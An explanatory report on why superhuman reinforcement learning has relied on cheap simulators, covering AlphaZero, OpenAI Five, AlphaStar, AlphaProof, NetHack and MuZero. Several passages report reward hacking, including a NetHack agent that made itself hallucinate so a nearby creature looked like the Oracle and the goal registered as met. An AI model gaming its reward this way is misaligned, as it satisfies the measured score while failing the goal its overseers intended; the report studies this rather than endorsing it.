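# Why superhuman reinforcement learning has depended on cheap simulators, and whether learned world models can replace them

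## What does a reinforcement learner need from the world it trains in?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It has to discover good actions by trying them, unlike a supervised learner, which trains on examples labelled with the right answers. An action may pay off only much later, so the agent also has to work out which of its earlier choices led to the reward. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the field's two distinguishing features.

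Reinforcement learning's best-known successes came in board games and video games, where a computer can play out millions of attempts quickly and losing does no harm. Robot arms, chemistry benches and labour markets lack these advantages. Whether the method can succeed in such settings too depends on exactly what the games provided.

### The loop, in a small maze

At each step, the agent observes its situation and takes an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then produces a new observation and a single number called the reward. One action, with the observation and reward that follow it, is one environment step. The agent chooses an action in each situation by a rule called the policy, and it learns by changing that rule.

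In a small example from Sutton and Barto, the environment is a maze of 47 open squares. The agent observes which square it is on and can move up, down, left or right. If it tries to move into an obstacle or the outer edge, it stays where it is. Every step earns a reward of 0 except the step into the goal, which earns 1. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the start and a new episode begins.

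What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the total reward it collects over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and in the maze it is 0.95. A route that reaches the goal in 14 steps therefore has a return of $0.95^{13}$, about 0.51, and a route of 20 steps has a return of about 0.38. With no discount ($\gamma = 1$), both routes would have a return of 1, and so would any other route that reached the goal, however long. Sutton and Barto give this problem as an exercise, in which a maze robot trained this way shows no improvement. A reward of −1 for every step before the escape would also solve the problem.

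The discount also sets the horizon, the number of steps ahead over which consequences count. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long technical overview of the field, gives the rule of thumb that a discount of $1 - 1/T$ corresponds to a horizon of about $T$ steps. The maze's discount of 0.95 therefore gives a horizon of about 20 steps. For a machine that acts every tenth of a second, 20 steps last two seconds, and a reward five seconds away keeps only about 8% of its weight. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent considers only the next reward.

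How does the policy get better? One common method, Q-learning, keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of square $s$ and action $a$. The number estimates the return from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent moves the estimate a little way towards what it has just found out:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

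The reward is $r$, the next square is $s'$, and $\alpha$, here 0.1, sets the size of the correction. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability 0.1 it picks at random, because otherwise it might never find actions better than the ones it currently favors.

All the estimates start at zero, so the agent wanders for about 1,700 steps in the first episode before it reaches the goal. Only the last step changes an estimate, raising the one for the final move from 0 to 0.1. In the second episode, the estimate for the move before it rises to 0.0095. Nonzero estimates spread back from the goal by about one square per episode, and the agent takes about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal play.

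Even a maze of 47 squares takes many moves to learn. Backgammon has roughly $10^{20}$ positions by Sutton and Barto's count, too many to store in a table, so a neural network replaces the table and estimates the value of new positions from similar ones it was trained on. The network makes large problems possible, but the agent still needs many trials. If the outcomes involve chance, it has to try each action many times before the average result is reliable. Some of the actions it tries have to be bad ones, which are harmless in a maze but can do serious damage on a road.

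### Learning with and without a model

The maze learner just described is model-free, meaning it cannot predict where an action will lead. A model-based learner can, so it can consider what would happen before it acts, or practise on predicted steps between the real ones.

Sutton and Barto test the difference in the same maze with an algorithm called Dyna-Q. After each real step, the agent records the outcome of that action on that square. Before its next real step, it picks some past square-action pairs at random and applies the Q-learning correction to each recorded outcome as if it had just happened. The agent needs about five episodes to reach near-optimal play with five of these extra updates per real step, and about three episodes with fifty. These are averages over 30 repetitions, and the settings were tuned in favour of the agent that does no extra updates.

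Rehearsal saves environment steps, but it may not save any computation, since the fifty-rehearsal agent makes 51 corrections for every real move. The trade hardly matters when the maze is a few lines of code, because a real step takes about as long as a rehearsed one. It matters much more for a wheeled robot in a plywood maze, where real steps are slow and rehearsed ones take almost no time.

This maze is an easy case for a model, though. An action always has the same result, so the agent can record it correctly after seeing it once, and the agent rehearses only moves it has already made. Sutton and Barto note that, in general, a model has to be reasonably accurate to be useful, and that where accuracy is hard to achieve, a model-free method may do better because it isn't affected by errors in a badly designed model.

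Despite its name, model-free learning usually still depends on a simulator. A model-free agent that learns a video game makes no predictions of its own, but it plays inside a program that computes the result of every button press, and it may need an enormous number of presses to learn. The engineers therefore have a very good model of the game, even though the agent has none. Whether an agent predicts anything is a separate question from where its experience comes from.

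*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the phrase "world model" as overloaded, and uses it both for models that designers supply and for models that a system learns. Because this report is about whether learned models can replace supplied ones, it uses a different name for each. A simulator is a hand-written program that computes what happens after each action, while a world model is learned from data and predicts what happens after each action. The code that runs the maze is a simulator, and the Dyna-Q agent's table of remembered outcomes is about the simplest possible world model.

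A reinforcement learner can learn from samples of what might happen, without a list of every possible outcome and its probability. Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with the sum of a dozen dice. Working out the probability of every possible total takes some care, while a program that rolls twelve dice and adds them up is trivial to write. This is a large part of why simulators suit reinforcement learning so well, because the people who write them only need to generate one plausible next event at a time, without solving the problem they are simulating.

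### Cheap steps, fidelity, resets and a score

Environments differ in what they offer a learner, and four properties do most of the work.

The time each trial takes is the easiest requirement to quantify. If a learner needs a million trials, running them one after another takes about 114 years at an hour each, or about 17 minutes at a millisecond each. Running a thousand at once cuts the 114 years to about six weeks, but requires buying and maintaining a thousand sets of apparatus. A thousand processor cores would finish the millisecond trials in one second.

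A million trials covers only one training run. Nan Jiang, who teaches reinforcement learning at the University of Illinois, writes in a July 2025 blog post, *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, that a new problem outside the familiar benchmarks can take many attempts even in a fast simulator. His students commonly need weeks or months before their code works at all. Thirty runs of a million trials each would take a little over eight hours at a millisecond per trial, and more than 3,400 years at an hour per trial.

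Fidelity is how closely a simulator or world model matches the real consequences of actions. Suppose a policy trains in the maze program and then controls the robot in the plywood maze. The program moves the agent exactly one square at a time, but the robot's wheels sometimes slip and leave it at an angle. That never happens in the program, so the policy has had no practice handling it. An error in a corner that no policy visits does no harm, but a learner visits many corners as it explores. It may even learn to score well by relying on the errors, a failure known as model exploitation.

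Resets come in a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, an episode ends and the agent returns to a starting position, as in the maze. In the strong form, the agent can return to any earlier state, which a program can provide by saving its memory and loading it again. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, relies on this to look ahead before it moves, trying one move, taking it back, and trying another from the same position. Outside a computer, even the weak form takes work. In another textbook task, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the pole has to be set upright again after each failure. This takes one line of code in a simulation, but with a physical cart it takes up someone's time. Some resets are impossible, such as returning a patient to their state before the first dose.

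The last property is an automatic score, a way to compute the reward without asking a person to judge each attempt. The rules of chess determine who wins, so a program can score 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The score also has to reflect what people want. Sutton and Barto point out that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and still lose the game. This is reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the stated reward but fails at the intended goal. A perfectly accurate simulator would not fix this, because the fault is in the reward.

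Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a similar list in November 2025, writing that a system can practise a task only if the environment is resettable, efficient and rewardable (quoted in Willison 2025). His list omits fidelity, presumably because he was thinking of tasks already done on a computer, such as programming, where the practice environment and the real one can be the same. In a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain call such environments central to how the leading AI companies train their models. They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year.

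### When the simulator is the task

How much fidelity a simulator needs depends on its purpose, and Jiang's post distinguishes two purposes that he thinks researchers keep confusing. A "digital twin" is a close replica of the real system, in which engineers train a policy that they then deploy in reality. A "vibe simulator", as he calls it for lack of a better name, captures only the essential behaviour of the real system. Engineers discard the policy they train in it and keep the procedure: how to collect data, which algorithm to run on them, and how to evaluate the result. They use the simulator to debug this procedure with few resources, then repeat it with data from the real system.

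Jiang came to the distinction through a misunderstanding. He had suggested building a simulator for a project on wireless networks, and his collaborator objected that modelling how the beams reflect would be a huge research project in itself. The collaborator was thinking of a digital twin, while Jiang wanted something crude to test the code on.

Engineers build a digital twin so that they can ignore the limits of the real system, but they have to copy those limits in a vibe simulator. If the learner will have only a fixed set of past records in the real project, it must also learn from a fixed set in rehearsal. Otherwise, the rehearsal tests the wrong thing. Jiang concedes that success in rehearsal guarantees nothing, but failure there does rule out procedures that had no chance of working.

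Jiang uses this to resolve an old dispute about resets. An algorithm called Go-Explore solved Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game, by having the emulator jump back to states it had reached before, and critics asked whether that was cheating. Jiang answers that it depends on the intended application. Resets are fair when an accurate simulator exists and the policy will be trained in it, but the result is not evidence about learning directly in a real system, which can't jump back to earlier states. That seems right, and the same reasoning applies to claims about how few environment steps a method needs, because the number of steps matters much more when they are taken in a real system.

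Jiang also mentions, in passing, applications that "are simulations themselves". A chess program that applies the rules correctly has perfect fidelity because the rules define the game, so a policy that wins in the program wins at chess. An Atari emulator is in practically the same position. A robot simulator, however, has to match a physical machine. Its developers choose equations for friction and contact and enter measured values for masses and motor delays, all of which are approximations. Jiang thinks accurate simulators are hardest to build where complex physical processes or human biology and psychology are involved. He works on problems with no digital twin in prospect and says that success is scarcest there, though he warns that his post may involve some armchair theorising.

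Even in a game, the rules don't specify how the opponent will play. Sutton and Barto give the example of a program learning noughts and crosses, which can predict the board after each of its own moves but has no model of the other player. Self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, supplies opponents of matching strength without any data on how people play. Simulating motorists or shoppers would require such data, because the simulation has to match how real people behave.

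### What counts as superhuman

"Superhuman" is most useful when it means better than the best people at a stated task under stated conditions, but much of the literature uses a lower standard. Atari researchers commonly report a normalised score on which random play is 0% and a particular human baseline is 100%. Some have called an agent superhuman once it scored above 100% on all 57 games in the standard set.

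*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) compared that baseline with the human world records, which were available for 58 of the 61 games it considered. On the same scale, the records had a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, a strong agent of the time, had a median of 200%, which was twice the baseline but far below the records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) made the same criticism and also proposed using world records as the standard. Beating the baseline doesn't show whether a later agent can beat the world record in a given game.

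Whether a result counts as superhuman depends on the test conditions as much as on the opponent. A chess result depends on how much time each side gets, and a video-game result depends on how fast the program may react and whether it receives the screen image or reads the game's memory directly. A robot that beats a champion on its own court, under its own lighting, has been shown to be superhuman only in that setting until it is tested elsewhere.

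## Where has reinforcement learning surpassed people, and was the simulator the reason?

Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning can surpass people comes from a few systems. The table below lists six of the best known. A TPU is a chip that Google designed for neural networks. A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation a machine does in a day at $10^{15}$ operations a second.

| System | Environment | Experience | Computing | Result against people |
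|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | 4.9 million games in three days; a longer run lasted 40 days | GPUs trained the networks; four TPUs played the matches | No human opponents; beat the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi, Go | 44, 24 and 21 million games | 5,000 TPUs playing and 64 training, for 9, 12 and 34 hours | No human opponents; beat the leading programs |
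| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2, with 17 of its 117 heroes | Tens of thousands of years of play (an estimate) | 770±50 petaflop/s-days over ten months | Beat the world champions 2–0; won 99.4% of 7,257 public games |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | 971,000 human replays, then 44 days of play between agents | 32 TPUs for each agent | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |
| Gran Turismo Sophy (2022) | Gran Turismo Sport | Over 45,000 driving hours for one solo agent | PlayStation 4 consoles running in real time, plus training machines | Beat four of the best drivers in a team contest |
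| AlphaProof (2024) | Lean, a proof checker | Attempts at about 80 million formal problems | About 80,000 TPU-days, then 2–3 days for each contest problem it solved | 28 points out of 42 at the mathematical olympiad, with a partner system: a silver medal |

Only OpenAI Five and Sophy beat the best people in direct competition. Wurman and colleagues described Sophy in *Nature* in 2022. According to the figures Vinyals and colleagues published in the same journal in 2019, AlphaStar was better than nearly everyone but not demonstrably better than the top professionals.

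AlphaGo Zero learned from the rules alone, and after three days it beat the original AlphaGo in all 100 games, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). DeepMind (2017) reported that after 40 days it was also stronger than Master, the version that had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, it used only four processing units. That greatly understates the computing power used for training, because the four TPUs were in the machine on which AlphaGo Zero played its later matches.

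AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish at chess, and won 90 and lost 8 against Elmo at shogi. Computers had been better than people at chess since the late 1990s, so we can safely infer that AlphaZero is superhuman even though it played no human.

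OpenAI Five's result comes with more conditions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, left out 100 of the game's heroes and a few awkward items, and scripted some decisions, such as the order in which heroes buy equipment. The agent also received about 16,000 values directly from the game at each step, while a human player has to click around the map to see them. In the public games, 29 teams beat the agent a total of 42 times. Human players abandoned about 44% of the games counted as its wins.

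### Six thousand years of chess

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. At a minute a move, the time limit in its test matches, two people would need about 6,700 years without sleep to play that many games, or 20,000 years at eight hours a day. AlphaZero's Go practice would take them about 6,000 years without sleep, and its shogi practice about 5,200. These estimates assume about 80 moves a game for chess and 150 for Go, the figures Berner and colleagues give, and around 115 for shogi.

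The games themselves are only a small part of what the simulator did. AlphaZero's neural network looks at a position and gives two outputs: a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a prediction of the final result, $v$. Before each move the program looks ahead with a tree search, which concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. The search ends with its own set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually better than the network's first guess. When the game is over, the rules give the result $z$, which is 1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

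$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term improves the network's predictions of who will win, and the second brings its guesses closer to the results of the search. The last term keeps its weights $\theta$ small. A better network improves the next search, which then provides a better target for training the network.

Every one of those searches needs the rules of the game. Silver and colleagues gave the program perfect knowledge of the rules and ran 800 simulations for each move in training, which comes to 64,000 simulated lines for an 80-move game and about 2.8 trillion for the whole chess run. Human players couldn't do these searches, which require going back to the same position 800 times before each move, although 5,000 pairs playing around the clock could in principle play the games themselves in about 16 months.

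### Proof checkers and test suites

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's approach to mathematics, with the proof checker Lean in place of the board game. In Lean, a mathematician writes a statement and then proves it one step at a time, using commands called tactics. For example, the classic proof that there is always a prime larger than $n$ can start with a tactic that introduces the smallest prime factor of $n! + 1$. Lean rejects a tactic if it is invalid and otherwise computes what remains to be proved. If nothing remains, the proof is complete and correct.

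Lean therefore meets every requirement for an environment listed in section 1. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat each tactic as an action with a reward of −1, so shorter proofs have higher returns. Their software saves and restores Lean's state, so the search can resume from any point it has visited. The environment involves no approximation, because a correct formal proof is by definition one that Lean accepts.

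Lean has no equivalent of the starting position in chess, from which self-play reaches all the other positions, so a prover needs a supply of problems. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million formal ones. Many translations changed the meaning of the original, but this did little harm because the agent could still practise by proving or disproving them.

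AlphaProof also had extensive training before its reinforcement learning began. Its network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words and symbols) of code and mathematical text, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs written by people. For the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues trained it further during the test, on variants of each problem. On past olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of computing per problem and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days per problem.

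At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem. Their combined score was one point short of gold. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each solution took far longer than contestants are allowed. By the standard of section 1, this performance is strong but not superhuman.

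Language models that write ordinary text can learn in a similar way. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer or runs each piece of code against a set of tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Hubert and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that more of this training keeps improving a model's reasoning. A test suite is a weaker check than Lean, though, because code can pass every test and still be wrong.

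By 2026 such models scored much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, without saying how much each contributed. Laboratories rarely publish such a breakdown. AlphaProof is a partial exception, because Hubert and colleagues plot its scores from the point where imitation ended and reinforcement learning began, and the scores rise steadily as training continues.

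A win in an automatically scored contest may have little to do with training on that task. An agent built by Sakana AI came first among more than 800 entrants in a programming contest, and the company attributes the result to using more computation to run existing models during the contest. Such results show what people can now build for tasks with automatic scores, but they are poor evidence about reinforcement learning specifically. The older systems, whose training is documented, make it easier to settle whether the simulator was the reason for superhuman performance.

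### What the six systems share

Simulator steps that take little compute are only one possible explanation for these successes. They may also be due to exact simulators, the ability to return to earlier states and search from them, clear scores, special properties of two-player games, or researchers' choice of convenient problems. The six systems differ in ways that help separate these explanations.

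| System | Search from saved states while training | Two sides in self-play | Human knowledge beyond the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| OpenAI Five | No | Yes | Hand-designed reward, some scripts |
| AlphaStar | No | Yes, in a league of agents | 971,000 replays |
| Gran Turismo Sophy | No | No: several cars, or one car alone | Hand-designed reward |
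| AlphaProof | Yes | No | Text, code and human proofs |

Beating people doesn't require search, self-play between two sides, or human data. OpenAI Five won without search, Sophy outdrove top players on solo laps, where there is no opponent, and AlphaZero learned without human data. AlphaZero did use the exact rules in its search, but its successor, MuZero, showed that those can be learned.

In every row, the system can run a huge number of trials, the environment is the task itself, and a program computes the score. Because these three conditions always occur together, we can't tell from the successes alone which of them matters.

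The simulators were affordable, but not always fast. Berner and colleagues ran their Dota games at about half normal speed, which let them run slightly more than twice as many at once and gather more experience in total. Gran Turismo runs only in real time. Experience was cheap because a company could buy more machines and run them all together. Berner and colleagues describe learning from about two million frames every two seconds. Over the 180 days of actual training, that comes to about 16,000 years of Dota if a "frame" is one frame of the game, or 66,000 if it is one decision by the agent.

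They also tested, at a smaller scale, whether so much fresh experience was necessary. Learning from each piece of data two or three times, instead of once, could halve the speed of training, and reusing it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent at all. Data only a few minutes out of date also slowed learning noticeably. These results are direct evidence that the supply of new steps mattered, but they apply to the algorithm used, which learns best from its current policy's own actions. The Dyna-Q agent in section 1, by contrast, rehearsed each step many times and benefited from it.

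Simulated trials were easy to run, which helped the engineers as well as the agent. Berner and colleagues repeatedly changed the game version, the reward and the network over the ten months, then used what they had learned to train a second agent from scratch. The second agent beat the first in over 98% of games. Its training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the computing used for the first, so most of the original computing had gone into finding out how to train the agent.

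### What self-play guarantees

Self-play is the most interesting of the rival explanations, because there is a theorem behind it. A game is zero-sum when one side's gain is the other's loss. Let $u(\pi,\sigma)$ be the average score of a player who uses policy $\pi$ against an opponent who uses policy $\sigma$. The opponent's average score is then $-u(\pi,\sigma)$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, for finite games of this kind with players who may randomise,

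$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma) \;=\; \min_{\sigma}\max_{\pi} u(\pi,\sigma) \;=\; v$$

A policy that achieves the maximum on the left scores at least $v$ on average against any opponent. If the players take turns going first, $v$ is zero, so the policy never loses on average. This is why a Go simulator can be exact in every respect needed to find such a policy without a model of how people play.

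In rock-paper-scissors, the safe policy is to pick each option a third of the time. Self-play doesn't necessarily lead to this policy, because an agent that learns to beat its latest self will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without improving. One remedy is to train against past selves too. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. AlphaStar went further by training in a league, in which some agents were trained to beat particular others.

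The theorem applies to a perfect solution, and no one has computed one for chess, Go or Dota. OpenAI Five lost to 29 teams, which showed that its play was still well short of perfect, at least in unusual positions. The theorem also gives no guarantee when there are three or more independent sides, or when the players share some interests. An agent may then learn habits that work only with copies of itself, which is a serious problem in negotiation games such as Diplomacy. Dota has ten heroes but only two sides, and one policy controlled all five heroes on a team, so it counts as a two-player game.

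Evenly matched opponents also keep the difficulty about right throughout training, even if it lasts ten months. A beginner playing another beginner wins about half the time, so the results are informative from the first game. A single-player task doesn't automatically adjust its difficulty to the player's skill.

### NetHack: a cheap, exact simulator and no victory

NetHack is a single-player game from 1987 that displays its dungeon as text and takes very little compute to run. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) explains that the version researchers use puts an interface around the original program and leaves the game unchanged. The simulator is therefore exact. Reinforcement learning still has not surpassed people at NetHack, which suggests that an exact simulator that takes little compute is not enough.

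Reinforcement learning has not surpassed people at NetHack. A player has to descend more than 50 levels through a dungeon that is different in every game, over tens of thousands of actions, and death is permanent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to working out which past actions mattered, since an action in one part of the dungeon can have consequences far away. People who play without guides take years to master the game.

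Scoring is also a problem. NetHack keeps a running score, but expert players can win while deliberately keeping theirs low, so an agent that maximises the score is not learning to win. Agents can exploit other goals too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment by Klissarov and colleagues in which an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle. The agent learned to make itself hallucinate, which changes how creatures appear on the screen, and the program recorded a success once something next to the agent looked like the Oracle. This was reward hacking, even though the environment's dynamics were perfectly accurate.

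BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on games, includes the *NetHack Learning Environment* and uses records of human play to better measure progress in it. An agent's score is how often people who reached the same deepest level and highest experience level went on to win, with starting positions counted as 0% and a win as 100%. In early results, the best model averaged 1.57%.

The best results in 2026 are much higher, though still well short of a win. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra's 20.6% as the best single-game score on the public leaderboard. The paper's own system reached 25.7% in one game, and 40.8% when the same agent played five games in a row and could consult a complete log of the earlier ones. All five games used the same random seed, so the agent could use what it had learned about the dungeon in earlier games, and 40.8% isn't comparable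 to a score in an unfamiliar dungeon. A score of 20.6% doesn't mean that the agent would win one game in five, because a person who reaches that point probably plays the rest better than the agent would.

Fox and colleagues built these agents from existing language models, which had already learned a good deal about NetHack from text, instead of having them practise the game millions of times. They gave the models a log and the tools to search it. For one model, the log raised the average of the best score over five games from 13.5% to 24.5%. Knowledge and memory seem to have contributed more here than plentiful simulator steps.

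A hand-written program called BotHack won NetHack in 2014, according to the background to *Will an artificial agent ascend in NetHack*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. BotHack relied on a trick for collecting unlimited items, and later versions of the game removed that trick.

Nobody seems to have used as much computing on NetHack as OpenAI used on Dota, and an effort of that size might succeed. But the explanation would then have to include the willingness to use that much computing and some way to make it productive in a game without self-play. An exact simulator whose steps take little computing would still not be enough by itself.

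### Montezuma's Revenge: what resets are good for

For years, algorithms made little progress on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, even though its emulator is fast and exact and its score is clear. Almost any mistake in the game is fatal, and the first reward comes only after a long series of correct moves. An agent that acts at random hardly ever completes the series, so it has almost no rewards to learn from.

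Go-Explore solved it, though its use of resets is disputed, as Section 1 mentioned. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) attributes earlier failures to two problems: agents forgot promising places they had found, and they kept taking random actions on the way back to places they did remember, so they often died before arriving. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached, each identified by a shrunken, blurry version of the screen. It picks one, has the emulator restore that exact state, takes random actions from there, and adds anything new to the archive. A second stage then trains a policy on the best routes found, with some randomness added to the game, because a memorised sequence of button presses would fail as soon as something unexpected happened.

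The resulting policy averaged 43,791 points, against 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human player. Ecoffet and colleagues then let the archive use the explorer's room, position and keys instead of a blurry image of the screen. This raised the average to about 1.7 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million. It is one of the few Atari results that meet the stricter standard in section 1, though someone had to decide which facts about the game to record.

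The main advance was the archive, a memory of which states to return to, rather than the ability to reset the emulator. *Go-Explore* (2019) notes that an ordinary tree search, which can return to earlier states any number of times, scores 0 on this game because there are too many possible sequences to try. Resets were useless without the archive. They weren't strictly required either, since Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns to remembered places using a learned policy, without restoring the emulator, and it too beats average human scores. Restoring a state does save a great many steps, because the return is reliable and takes no game steps.

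A second experiment also shows that large amounts of simulated practice don't help if the algorithm never finds a reward. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, with a reward only at the end. A standard algorithm, also used to train OpenAI Five, practiced for a billion frames without receiving a single reward. Go-Explore found successful routes, and the policies trained on them put the object on the right shelf in 99% of trials.

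### StarCraft: human games as well as a simulator

StarCraft II has every property on the list except an easy path to good play. It has two sides, a clear winner, an exact simulator and unlimited games. DeepMind still began by training AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. That stage alone produced an agent rated above about 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning in the league then raised that to 99.8%.

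The human games continued to matter after the imitation stage. Berner and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's choices about what to build, and in what order, were conditioned during training on statistics from human replays. This kept the agents exploring strategies that people had found worthwhile. An agent exploring at random would have to find by chance a plan that is rewarded only after thousands of correct actions, the same problem as in Montezuma's Revenge.

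OpenAI Five's designers gave it human knowledge through its rewards rather than through human games. Winning a game of Dota takes about 20,000 decisions, so they used their own familiarity with the game to add smaller rewards for collecting resources and penalties for deaths. They say these extra signals were important for successful training. AlphaProof had human proofs to imitate. Of the systems in the table, only the two that play board games learned from little more than the rules, and those two play short games and search before every move.

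The harder it is to find a first success by chance, the more outside help an agent needs. People have supplied that help as example games, intermediate rewards, a large archive of text, or a good description of what counts as a new place. A simulator instead makes it easier to improve on the first success.

### Did researchers just choose convenient problems?

Reinforcement learning's famous successes have cheap simulators partly because of a selection effect: researchers have certainly favored some problems because they are easy to simulate. Chess, for example, has attracted researchers since the beginnings of computing, partly because it is so easy to put on a computer. If researchers had seriously tried reinforcement learning only where trials were inexpensive, all the famous successes would have cheap simulators even if the method worked equally well everywhere, and the simulators would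 not be the reason for those successes.

The successful projects' results also cover only selected parts of their domains. OpenAI Five played with only 17 of Dota 2's heroes. AlphaProof left olympiad geometry to another system because Lean's library didn't cover it well, and it solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. The failures that would balance the record are less visible because few people publish accounts of games their methods couldn't learn.

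I don't think selection can be the whole explanation, because results within a single task also depend on how much the agent plays. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish only after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, or roughly 19 million games. If it had been limited to a million games, it would have been the weaker player. The choice of chess doesn't affect that comparison, and the same reasoning applies to the Dota experiments on reusing data.

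Ecoffet and colleagues say simulators are central because current algorithms need a very large number of trials and because learning by trial and error in the real world can be dangerous. If they are right, researchers favour these problems partly because they suit the method's needs, so the choice of problems should not be counted entirely as a rival explanation.

The lack of superhuman results in laboratories or hospitals doesn't show that reinforcement learning must fail there, because very few people have been able to try it at anything near the scale used for games.

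### Necessary, sufficient or neither?

Besides a cheap simulator, an agent needs a score that reflects the real goal and some way of reaching a first success, through well-matched opponents, human examples or a good method of exploration. NetHack has had a cheap simulator for years, but no learned agent has won the game. Montezuma's Revenge also had one for years before anyone found a way to explore it.

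A simulator isn't strictly necessary either. No theorem requires experience to come from a program, and given enough time, 5,000 pairs of chess players could have supplied AlphaZero's games, though not its searches. In practice, however, the algorithms that produced the results in the table needed an enormous amount of experience, and computers were the only affordable source of it. I put more weight on this than on any of the rival explanations.

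Simulator fidelity is the factor these cases leave most uncertain. Every environment in the table was the task itself, so none shows how much worse a policy becomes when its simulator is slightly wrong. This gap matters a great deal for learned world models, which could supply plentiful experience where nobody can write an exact program but are always slightly wrong.

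## How does MuZero plan without being given the rules?

AlphaZero looks ahead using a program that applies the rules of the game without error. MuZero, the successor that DeepMind introduced in 2019, looks ahead in much the same way but replaces that program with a world model learned from play. Using a learned model instead of an exact one did not weaken play in board games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

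The same algorithm learned 57 Atari games from the screen image, with a median score of 2,041% of the human baseline. That was the best result for any learning agent at the time, though well below the human world records.

### Three networks in place of the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves there, and recognise when the game has ended. In place of the rules, MuZero uses three neural networks, which are trained together and have combined weights $\theta$.

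- The representation network turns what the agent has observed into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers: $s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t)$.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: $r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each action and an estimate of the return from there: $\mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$.

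In Atari, the input includes the last 32 screens, or about 885,000 colour values, while the hidden state has 9,216 numbers. The design doesn't require any of those numbers to represent the position of a ball or a chess piece, and MuZero has no network for turning a hidden state back into a picture.

The dynamics network predicts a single outcome for each action. This suits chess, where a move always has the same result, but not a game with dice. A later variant, Stochastic MuZero, also models chance events so that it can play games such as backgammon.

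### One move of noughts and crosses

Suppose MuZero has learned noughts and crosses and is playing crosses. It holds the top-left and top-middle squares, and its opponent holds the middle-left and centre squares. MuZero can win immediately in the top-right corner. If it plays elsewhere, the opponent threatens to win at middle right. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The representation network encodes the board, and the prediction network gives a probability of 0.3 to the top-right corner, 0.4 to middle right and 0.1 to each of the three bottom squares. At this point the real game program also tells MuZero which squares are free. The search then runs many simulations, each of which follows one line of play through the model. At every choice, it takes the action with the highest value of

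$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value the search has found after that action, scaled so that a loss is 0 and a win is 1. $P$ is the probability the network assigns to the action, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The factor $c$ is about 1.25 and grows very slowly as the search continues.

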